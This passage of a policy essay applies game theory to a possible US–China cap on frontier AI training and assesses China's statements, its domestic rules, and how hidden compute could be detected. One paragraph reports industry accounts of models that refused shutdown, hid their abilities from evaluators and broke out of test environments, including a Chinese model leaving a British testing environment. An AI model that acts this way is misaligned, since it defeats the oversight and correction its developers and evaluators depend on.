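Poor detection can also wreck a deal that everyone is keeping. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, draws on years of international work against money laundering to argue that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. If Beijing held back its developers while believing that American labs were secretly advancing, Wagman writes, it would have "every reason to defect". Some in China are already suspicious. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium'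 is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts who see both sides of the American debate as attempts to contain China. The article appeared in Global Times, a state newspaper, so it is better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese leaders privately believe.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Aschenbrenner's reasoning resembles a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND research organisation in 1950. Two suspects, questioned separately, can each stay silent or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

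In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each does better to go after the stag if they expect the other to help, and to settle for a rabbit if they doubt it. Political scientists have used both games to describe arms races. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that Robert Jervis, who wrote a classic study of how states threaten one another by arming, analysed the problem both ways.

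The table applies the two games to a ban on frontier training. Higher numbers are better, and only their relative sizes matter.

| What the two countries do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races while the other holds back | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing whether its rival holds back (5 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0), so both race and get 1. In the stag hunt, a country that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, because it gets 3 by holding back and 2 by racing. Mutual restraint is stable, meaning that neither side gains by being the only one to abandon it. But mutual racing is stable too, so two countries that start out afraid of each other can keep racing.

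The two columns differ only in what a country gets by racing alone, so showing that a race would be terrible for everyone is not enough to escape the dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list five kinds of catastrophe that a race makes more likely, including AI takeover, deliberate misuse and preventive war, and they therefore lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1. But they leave racing alone at 4 and mutual restraint at 3, so each country still gains by racing. To escape the dilemma, they need the value of racing alone to fall below 3. They argue for this partly by questioning premise 3, since a country might need to be very far ahead, not just one step, before its AI gave it a decisive advantage.

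Some analyses build their conclusion into their assumptions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. By that definition, a country that pauses alone always loses security, and the paper concludes that everyone will cut safety to the minimum. But the formula has no term for a disaster that hits both countries, so the result would be the same however great the risk of one.

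### How much danger makes cheating unattractive

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates how likely a loss of control must be to remove the incentive to race. Suppose one country has paused and the other is considering racing. The racer will either build a superintelligence it can control, which it values at W, or lose control, which it values at −D. If the probability of losing control is p, racing has an expected value of (1 − p)W − pD, while holding back has a value of zero. Racing is therefore no better than holding back once p reaches W/(W + D).

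If doom is as bad as winning is good, p has to be 50 percent, which is roughly the figure Ash had in mind. If doom is nine times as bad, 10 percent is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent is enough. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect these figures, because a country that races alone isn't worried about losing. This is a good reply to Ash on the temptation to cheat, but a weaker one on whether to trust a treaty, where the harm of being left behind matters a great deal.

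A reader of the post objected that the gain from winning might be as large as the loss from doom. An ageing leader, for example, might hope that superintelligence would bring a much longer life. The threshold would then rise back towards 50 percent.

The threshold is lower for milder measures, because a modest danger can cancel out a modest gain. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, consider countries that will develop human-level AI anyway and choose only whether to accelerate by neglecting safety. If acceleration raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent, and being first is worth 10 more than being second, the gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 10, or 2. If acceleration also adds a shared risk that lowers each country's expected payoff by more than 2, the game is a stag hunt. Repeated rounds normally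 help cooperation too, because players can punish cheating later, but Abraham and colleagues point out that this game ends once somebody builds the technology. By then it may be too late for punishment.

These examples all treat the countries as equals, but China is behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for a gap and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In its model, if the rivals are well matched and the winner takes everything, restraint is the best reply to restraint once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. If the leader would instead win 73 percent of the time when both countries make the same choice, that threshold falls to about 0.4 for the leader and rises to about 2.8 for the laggard. This is because the leader would probably still win if both held back, while the laggard would gain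 a lot by racing alone.

That gives the suspicion about China some support, and it comes from people who favour a moratorium (two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute). Roussel and colleagues nevertheless think governments are becoming worried enough for a moratorium to serve their interests. The evidence for this is mostly Western and a few years old, and it includes the Biden order on AI safety that Trump revoked.

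These games depend on what leaders believe, and some leaders' preferences may fit neither game. A president who calls the danger a hoax and expects America to win would prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. Game theorists call this deadlock. According to the LessWrong post, it can arise for the side more likely to win when the risk of doom is low.

### How much inspection it takes

Return to the prisoner's dilemma column and add inspectors. A rival that keeps the agreement gets 3. If it cheats, it gets 5 when nobody notices and 0 when the other side catches and punishes it. Call the chance of being caught in time d. Cheating is then worth 5(1 − d) on average, and the rival complies if

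3 ≥ 5(1 − d), which means d ≥ 0.4.

Inspectors who catch 40 percent of violations could therefore still deter a rival that reasons this way. If successful cheating were worth 10, they would need to catch 70 percent.

If cheating is worth only 2, because uncontrolled AI endangers the cheater as well, the rival complies without any inspection, as long as it trusts the other side to comply. This is the stag hunt again. With the payoffs in the table, a country should hold back only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that its rival is doing so. Inspection would still be useful, but for reassuring honest parties rather than deterring cheating. With Katzke and Futerman's more lopsided payoffs (10 each for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 each for a race and 0 for the country left behind), a one-in-nine chance would be enough to justify holding back. This is why they think verification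 can be far from perfect.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, solves a fuller version in which inspection costs money and a country caught cheating faces a renewed race instead of a fixed punishment. If mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2 and a race 1, a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. But at that detection rate, a government that cheated anyway, through miscalculation or because it valued winning more than outsiders had supposed, would go undetected 68 percent of the time.

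In Gan's model, a pause also becomes harder to enforce the longer it lasts. Both countries keep accumulating chips while training is stopped, so a country that starts cheating later can catch up faster. In the main example, the country behind would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position if it cheated from the beginning, but less than 6 months if it started two years in. Inspectors therefore have to work faster, which costs more. After about month 19, deterrence costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. Halving the price of monitoring moves that point to about month 32, while doubling it means the agreement never starts.

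These figures come from assumed payoffs, so the months shouldn't be taken literally. But the mechanism is plausible, and it is a problem for Plan A, whose pause would last five years. It also suggests that a long pause should restrict building new computing capacity as well as using it.

### Whether the United States should sign

Besides deterring the rival from cheating, Washington has to decide whether to take the risk of signing. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to the United States, open competition is worth 1, and being cheated is worth 0. Suppose also, for simplicity, that if the United States signs, China will either comply or cheat without being caught, and that the chance of undetected cheating is q. Signing is then worth 3(1 − q) on average, which is more than open competition as long as q is below 2/3.

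If being cheated is a disaster worth −5, signing is worth 3(1 − q) − 5q, or 3 − 8q, and the United States should sign only if q is below 1/4. It is less willing to take a chance because it has more to lose, even though China's behaviour and the inspectors' skill have not changed.

The chance of undetected cheating, q, is usually smaller than the chance that inspectors miss a violation, because the rival may not cheat at all. Inspectors who catch 40 percent of violations would deter a rival that values successful cheating at 5, but not one that values it at 10. If American officials think there is a 20 percent chance that China is the second kind of rival, q is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percent, and they should sign even if being cheated is worth −5. If they think the chance is 50 percent, q is 30 percent and they should refuse. An official who says inspections would miss most violations and an advocate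 who says they would deter most governments could both be right.

The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows how to measure what mutual restraint is worth to the United States, or whether being cheated would mean a loss of five units or fifty. Changing them shows where people disagree. If competition is worth −5 because it will probably end in loss of control, then being cheated is no worse than refusing to sign, and the United States should sign however likely cheating is. If competition is worth more than 3 because the United States will win and the danger is imaginary, it should refuse even a treaty that nobody could break. Between those extremes, the decision depends on how likely undetected cheating is and how bad it would be, and evidence might help with both questions.

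Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that cooperation can become possible once the game includes shared risks such as misuse and misalignment. The argument against limits is therefore weakest when made to someone who thinks the danger is large. Amodei thinks it is large but still accepts much of the argument.

### What advocates of slowing down concede

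Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave three reasons for calling a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". The first, that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", is close to premises 3 and 4. The other two are that AI will bring great benefits and that people can build it safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. These two reasons have nothing to do with China, so someone who holds them could reject a long pause even if every country were certain to keep it.

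He nevertheless wants development to slow down, and in a post on X on 6 December he went a little further than his essay. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he opposed a pause by the American industry alone and called the chances of China joining a global one "very low", "but we should try". This is hard to reconcile with calling a pause undesirable a week earlier, unless he meant a pause without China.

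Amodei thought it more realistic that democracies would use export controls and better security to constrain China, while China limited its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party's hold on power. In stag hunt terms, he expects Chinese leaders to value racing less than holding back, with or without a treaty. He may be right about the Party's fears, but export controls might make China less willing to hold back. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that falls further behind must fear catastrophe more before restraint becomes its better option.

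Other people on the safety side agree that the race matters but dispute how much caution would set the US back. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts that the more important AI is, the more it matters that "the free world get it first". It then argues that safety rules would have too small an effect on the race to matter, and that nobody can be sure which side the effect would favour. That is a reasonable defence of testing and reporting requirements, but it doesn't apply to a cap on training compute, which is meant to slow progress a lot.

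### One-sided restraint and a verified mutual limit

People who want a pause or a cap usually reply that this is an argument against the United States stopping while China carries on, whereas they want both countries to stop and each to be able to check that the other has. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work inside labs and data centres, examine the hardware by hand and question employees about their work.

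Critics sometimes argue against a unilateral moratorium that nobody has proposed. Roussel and colleagues describe how the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, responded to the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The institute cited a Chinese company's plan to spend more than $53 billion pursuing superintelligence, and warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That warning may well be right. But a Chinese company's spending plans without an agreement are weak evidence of what China would do under one, just as American spending plans don't prove that America would cheat.

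Supporters of this reply ask for verification, so they have to show that verification works, and premise 2 directly challenges that. Katzke and Futerman themselves cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could avoid exposing secrets because superintelligence projects would be distinct enough from ordinary AI, but they admit this would get harder if developers could train such systems on less hardware or across many sites.

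Even a one-sided pause could help if it is short. *America First*, a 2026 post prompted by the July letter, examines whether the United States could pace development alone, since it needs China's agreement only if China could overtake it. In Gan's model, a leader six months ahead can stop completely for about 12 months before the follower catches up, because most of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader. A one-sided pause of that length cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent, and a mutual pause cuts it to 27 percent. Those percentages rest on a deliberately alarming scenario and on the assumption that the danger ends for everyone once one country finishes safely. The 12-month figure also comes from one of the AI Futures Project's own estimates, which Gan built into the model. After a year the leader has used up its lead, while two countries that trust their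 inspectors could pause for longer.

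## Whether China would ignore an agreement

Nobody has yet offered China a treaty that limits frontier AI, so there is no record of China keeping or breaking one. The evidence on premise 1 is indirect and comes from how Beijing responded to the American calls to slow down, what limits China has proposed or adopted, and what it would gain by cheating.

China could refuse to sign an agreement, sign and then train in secret, or sign and comply because the limit served its own interests. People who say that China would ignore an agreement rarely specify whether they mean it would refuse to sign or cheat. Most of the public evidence concerns refusing.

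### How Beijing answered Amodei

In his September essay, Amodei asked for China's cooperation but also for tougher treatment of China. He urged Washington to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China, and to act against smugglers (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the essay was more evidence that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI". An editorial in the Global Times, a state-run tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026).

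The same newspaper interviewed three Chinese researchers, including the telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang, who said Amodei accepted that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. That description is hostile but roughly accurate, since Amodei wrote that he wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". Chinese officials were unlikely to welcome that goal.

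Two days later, in the Global Times article that presented both American camps as wanting to contain China, Qi quoted the industry analyst Ma Jihua, who said that "No company will actually slow down" and that they all wanted others to do so. Anthropic did slow down in November, by about six weeks. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), another article in the same paper, quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who said that AI governance must not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". Xin also complained that Washington's preoccupation with China was pushing safety aside. He objected to American terms but seemed to want more attention to safety.

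Analysts outside the state press also expected China to refuse. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, because Beijing regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability". The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes him from a report in The Guardian. In Forlini's *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the balance of technological power and "will pursue his own agenda".

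All this is good evidence that China would reject a slowdown designed to keep it behind, but weaker evidence about a deal that bound both countries equally, because Amodei hadn't proposed one.

Other Chinese coverage was less hostile to Western warnings. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, an AI Frontiers study, examined more than 60 mainland Chinese media pieces about four recent Western essays on advanced AI. Many summarised the safety arguments seriously but often left out sensitive subjects, such as competition with the United States and the Communist Party's control. A Chinese reader could therefore read the warnings about AI without seeing the argument that America should win the competition.

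Amodei's remark that the world should try for a pause that included China was closer to an equal offer. When reporters asked about it on 8 December, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called for "a global governance framework based on broad consensus" and for measures to stop AI from getting out of control. The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) reports no direct answer from her on the pause. Her tone was friendlier than the ministry's in September, but the idea came from a chief executive, not the American government, so she had little reason to commit either way.

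### What Xi has said

Xi Jinping talks about losing control of AI more readily than Trump does. In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he said that with AI advancing at "a staggering speed", governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects this and similar statements. MIRI wants a treaty, so the selection is naturally hopeful. Fortune (2026) reported that in the same speech Xi objected to "overstretching" national security and said no single nation should dominate AI.

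Xi used similar language in Washington on 24 September. In his arrival remarks, which the state news agency Xinhua published as *Full text* (2026), he said the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. In his talks with Trump, he said they had more reasons to cooperate than to compete and should use their strengths "rather than guarding against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). In *Xi calls for ‘healthy’ competition between China and US*, Semafor's correspondent Ruberry (2026) also interpreted his remarks as a call for healthier competition.

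A government could endorse "human control" and still plan to train a model ten times larger than any that exists, if it believed its engineers could control the model. Xi proposed talks on the risks and joint work against misuse, and the two sides agreed to hold talks and set up a channel for reporting incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). Before the visit, Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the advisory firm DGA, told Forlini that Xi wanted a "serious dialogue on frontier AI model safety". But he thought an agreement was "a long way" off, because the two governments didn't yet agree on how to test models or which ones to test.

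### What China has proposed abroad

China has asked for international rules on AI for several years. According to MIRI, its foreign ministry supported talks on an international AI institution under the United Nations in October 2023. The next month China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement of principles on AI safety, with the United States and others. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework "as soon as possible". *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), which China published that month, describes AI as "an international public good".

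Li's government proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the same time, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. It has its headquarters in Shanghai, and its aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil among the founders and describes the organisation as outside the UN system.

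These initiatives commit China to talk, train people from developing countries and support common standards, but none appears to commit it to a cap on training compute or model capabilities. WAICO might one day host negotiations on such a cap, but of the founders just named, only China is close to the frontier.

China also wants a different kind of agreement from the one Washington might accept. Its officials keep asking for "multilateralism" and a framework with broad consensus, which Kratsios has rejected on behalf of the United States. A bilateral deal with its own inspectors might overcome American objections, but Beijing would have to compromise on its preference for a global forum. The two countries could fail to agree for this reason alone, even if neither intended to cheat.

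### What China has adopted at home

On the day the state-run Global Times reported the commerce ministry's attack on Amodei, Chinese regulators published the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which describes much the same danger. TC260, China's main standards committee for cybersecurity and AI, wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), in the state outlet China Daily, reports that the framework was released on 14 September at the opening of a national cybersecurity week in Jinan.

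The committee had already published versions in 2024 and 2025. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces how the language grew more specific. In 2024 the drafters wrote that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. In 2025 they added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first. The 2026 version treats the acceleration as under way, describing a trend of "recursive self-improvement" whose speed and direction may exceed what humans can predict and control.

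TC260 also describes models that, by industry accounts, refused to shut down, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of test environments and into real systems. Amodei worries about the same events. A Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got out of a British government testing environment in August, according to Reuters. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, told The Guardian there was "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government.

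There is less common ground on what to do about it. In its framework, TC260 calls promoting innovation the "first priority" of AI governance and says China should study shared guidelines for catastrophic risks. The framework would grade risks partly by how intelligent a system is, which could one day support stricter rules for the most capable models. But in an interview with the state broadcaster CCTV, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng explained that the framework has no mandatory force, although regulators can use it as a benchmark when they judge companies. A company could train a larger model without violating it.

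China's binding rules mostly apply to products offered to the public. It has had a register of algorithms since 2022. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers of many public services to pass a security assessment, but they exempt models not offered to the Chinese public, so a lab could train a very capable model for internal research without being covered. In May 2026 regulators issued guidelines for AI agents, which ask developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour and leave users the final say over an agent's decisions. China has not proposed embedded monitors like Anthropic's, though its standards let developers hire outside assessors.

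China has a fairly elaborate system for supervising AI, more so than the United States, but nothing in it amounts to a cap. There is also no well-known case of the Chinese government stopping a company from training a model because it might become too capable. Such a case would be much stronger evidence that China would honor an agreement than further speeches by its officials.

### What China would gain and lose

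China's incentives depend on the measure. A mutual pause would keep China behind, while a permanent cap would let it catch up. If American companies slowed down voluntarily, China could catch up without signing anything. Unless Beijing is very worried about the dangers of AI, it should therefore prefer a cap to a pause, and one-sided American restraint to either.

Amodei's version of pacing is probably the least attractive to Beijing, because it would keep the American lead and the chip controls. Even a pause would put China at a disadvantage if those controls stayed in place. American companies could keep buying advanced chips while training stopped, and Chinese companies couldn't buy nearly as many, so the United States would be better placed to race when the pause ended. TC260 lists foreign export controls among the risks to China's AI supply chain, so Beijing would presumably demand relief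 from them as part of a deal. Washington would then have to relax some of the controls, its main tool for staying ahead, in return for a promise it doesn't trust.

A narrower gap might make China more likely to comply, because in Roussel and colleagues' model restraint is harder to justify for a country that is far behind. Qi cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. A benchmark gap is hard to convert into months, and Amodei thinks the American lead is more substantial. But if the Chinese state press is right that China has nearly caught up, China would lose less from an agreement that froze the ranking than it would have in the past.

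China might also find a cap on training easier to accept than its rhetoric suggests, because much of its strategy is to use AI widely. The News International describes a Five-Year Plan built around putting AI into industry, with local governments offering money and cheap rent to AI firms. One specialist reports in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that many visitors to the July conference where Xi spoke went to see humanoid robots. A cap that let factories keep using existing models would leave much of this strategy intact, though it would still hurt Moonshot, Alibaba and other companies that want to lead the world in AI.

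The other reason to expect restraint is that the Communist Party wants to keep control. It censors chatbots and is unlikely to welcome a system that nobody can switch off. Some of its advisers also appear sincerely worried. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes China's AI safety institute as promoting experts who seem "genuinely concerned about catastrophic AI risks", but it also judges that AI safety had become a possible policy priority in China that ranked behind economic growth.

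Fear can also make a government speed up AI development. On 13 September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten the country's critical infrastructure, and he called for stronger AI security. An official who worries about American hacking tools may want better Chinese ones. Chinese leaders may also be as confident as American leaders that they can control the AI they build. Su suggested that centralised authority might help China respond to an AI disaster, but Leia Wang of Carnegie doubted that either government was ready for a real loss of control.

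Western specialists draw different conclusions from these incentives. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urges the two governments to discuss pacing directly. Siddiqui, Clare and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries and found potential common ground for dialogue, though governments can agree that a risk exists and still disagree about what they would give up to reduce it. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of Carnegie recommends "AI safety in parallel", a modest approach that doesn't require a binding deal.

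Critics summarised in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* expect Beijing to use talks as cover for complaining about export controls, and point to its history of dissembling in arms control and military communication. China sent a delegation led by diplomats instead of technical experts to the only round of AI talks under Biden, in Geneva in 2024, and little came of it. ChinaFile also notes that Beijing has since paid more attention to AI risks and that the two countries have made limited agreements before. In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Neither had to give up much, so that agreement is only slight evidence of how China would treat a cap that required it to give up a great deal.

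In an earlier agreement, made in 2015, Xi and Obama promised that neither government would support hacking to steal commercial secrets, but the agreement provided for no inspectors. The security company FireEye recorded fewer Chinese intrusions around then, although the decline had begun a year before. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. China may have cut back for its own reasons and stopped cooperating once those reasons weakened, roughly as one would expect of a government that complies out of self-interest.

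### Does "authoritarian" predict cheating?

There are sensible reasons to trust democracies more to keep an agreement. An American president who secretly broke a treaty would have to worry about journalists, courts, opposition politicians and employees who might leak. Xi has much less to fear from any of these. But elections can also bring in a president who openly abandons a predecessor's agreements.

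Political scientists have found some support for both views. In 2003 Brett Ashley Leeds examined whether states honoured their alliances in wartime and found that democracies were less likely to break them. She also found that major powers were more likely to break them than minor ones, which gives some reason to doubt both China and the United States. The next year, however, Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued that democracies make less reliable allies because their policies shift with their politics.

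Results from other treaties are mixed too. Beth Simmons reported in 2000 that governments with a strong rule of law complied more with International Monetary Fund rules on currencies, but that democracy itself did not improve compliance. Chinese courts are not independent of the Party, so her findings give a reason to doubt that China would comply, though one that has little to do with elections. In 2008 James Vreeland found that dictatorships that allowed several parties tended to torture more than other dictatorships and were also more likely to join the UN Convention against Torture. Those governments signed without complying, but torture victims have no way to retaliate against a government, whereas a country that discovers cheating on an AI cap can restart its own training.

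Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that autocrats who answer to other powerful people can make threats about as credibly as democratic leaders can, but that autocrats who have concentrated power in their own hands are less able to. If the same is true of promises, Xi's are less credible than his recent predecessors' because he has concentrated more power in himself.

None of these studies is about a treaty like an AI cap. High compliance rates can also be misleading, as George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom pointed out in 1996, because governments mostly sign treaties that require what they would have done anyway. A cap on frontier training would require much more. Knowing that a government is authoritarian therefore seems to be at best a modest reason to expect cheating, and a poor substitute for asking what that government would gain by it. It is a stronger reason to worry about secrecy,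 since a closed political system has fewer people who will expose a violation.

Chinese commentators have their own doubts about the United States. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some of them think Washington seeks guardrails when its technological lead is small and applies pressure when it is large. Some also ask why a country without a basic federal law on AI should lead the conversation on safety. They could add that the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. An American promise to pause might last only until the next election, so Beijing would have to plan for a US withdrawal, just as Washington plans for Chinese cheating.

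### Russia and other states

Few of the authoritarian rivals that American officials sometimes speak of have enough chips to compete at the frontier. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance in the AI supercomputers it had identified and China about 15 percent, with all other countries, including American allies, sharing the rest. The United States and its partners cut Russia off from legal purchases of advanced chips after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia would set a bad example by refusing to join a treaty, but it could not soon take the lead in AI.

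A treaty with a very low cap needs many more countries to comply than one that only restrains frontier training, because more countries could exceed it. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 1,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, a model from 2020, perform about 1.25 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. They would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty in about three months, and Russia could probably manage that. The same chips would need about 25 years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a size that leading American companies had probably passed by 2025.

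The authoritarian states most likely to become important are in the Persian Gulf. In late 2025 the United States approved large sales of advanced Nvidia chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Both countries need American permission to buy more, so the United States could make compliance with an agreement a condition of sale. It has no such leverage over China, which makes its own chips.

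## Whether cheating could be detected

Premise 2 is that the United States would not notice in time if a country secretly broke a cap. With present methods, that country would need one or more buildings full of specialised chips to train its model. How plausible the premise is depends mainly on the level of the cap, because a lower cap can be broken with fewer chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the inspectors' work into three jobs: tracking newly made chips, finding existing chips that nobody has declared, and making sure that declared chips aren't doing anything forbidden. After comparing eight proposals, they concluded that most of the thinking had gone into watching declared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first.

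### Why proposals count chips

An engineer can copy code and data without leaving much trace, but advanced chips come from very few places. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a fairly small number of factories could therefore count nearly every new chip, although China would have to let them into the factories on its territory. Chips also use a lot of electricity and produce heat that their owners have to remove.

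The usual unit for counting is the H100, an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose one achieves 40 percent of its top speed. In a day it does

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips for 100 days, while a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 290 chips for the same time. Parshall (2026) estimates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that 16 H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. That works out to 1.6 kilowatts per chip.

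| Size of run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power they draw | Chips needed for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.5 MW | 40 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 5 MW | 400 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 47 MW | 4,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 470 MW | 40,000 |

Less precise arithmetic, which many developers now use, would roughly halve the number of chips.

The published proposals span the whole table. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the strictest limit is Scher and colleagues' 10²⁴ FLOP, another proposal sets it at 10²⁵, and two others at 10²⁷. Catching a violation of the strictest cap could mean finding a few hundred chips, while for the loosest it means finding a few hundred thousand.

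The last column shows how much a longer run would help a cheat, but a longer run also risks being out of date when it finishes. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula for the longest run worth starting, T = 1/(g₁ + g₂ + g₃), where g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At recent growth rates, T is about four and a half months. If a treaty slowed all three as much as Rahman assumes, T would be about two years, so slowing the field would also give cheats more time.

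### Looking for large hidden sites

Analysts can recognise a large data centre in satellite images by its cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s give off about 10 MW of heat, and removing it requires cooling towers or large chiller plants, which are unusual on a fairly small building. A thousand chips need only chillers like those at hospitals and hotels, and a hundred fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which Joshua Clymer's automated classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed every one below it.

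Nobody had tried to disguise those buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if someone did, outsiders could not rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A 100-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need a number of H100s within that range, while a 100-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need well over 100,000.

A hidden site of that size also needs power, and Scher and colleagues point out that the transmission lines are visible even in public satellite images. Burying the lines, they add, would take a long time and would itself be visible. They doubt that large secret government data centres exist yet. If they are right, a country that wanted one would still have to build it while others could watch, which is a reason to start monitoring before any treaty is signed.

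*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a government could put the equivalent of 100,000 H100s under the sea, but only under demanding conditions. Few companies make the pressure vessels, and anyone can track the ships that lay power cables. A disused mine with its own generators would be easier to maintain, and an ordinary-looking factory would be easier still because its deliveries and staff would not arouse suspicion.

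Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites, provided inspectors can trust the records. Most businesses use far less power at night, while a training cluster runs around the clock. Utilities already look for suspicious electricity use. Parshall says Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of what 16 H100s need. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared the power leaving its substations with the power its customers' meters recorded, and cut electricity theft by cannabis growers by more than 80 percent.

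Parshall leaves out sites that generate their own power and assumes nobody has falsified the meter readings. The method would therefore suit an American agency looking for a rogue American company. It would be much weaker against a secret Chinese government project, because the Chinese state owns the main grid companies and could alter their records.

### Spreading a run over many small sites

A violator might also train a model without a large site. In ordinary training the chips exchange results after every batch of data, so developers put them at one site. A newer family of methods, DiLoCo, gives each of several sites a complete copy of the model. The sites train their copies separately for a while and then combine the changes over the internet.

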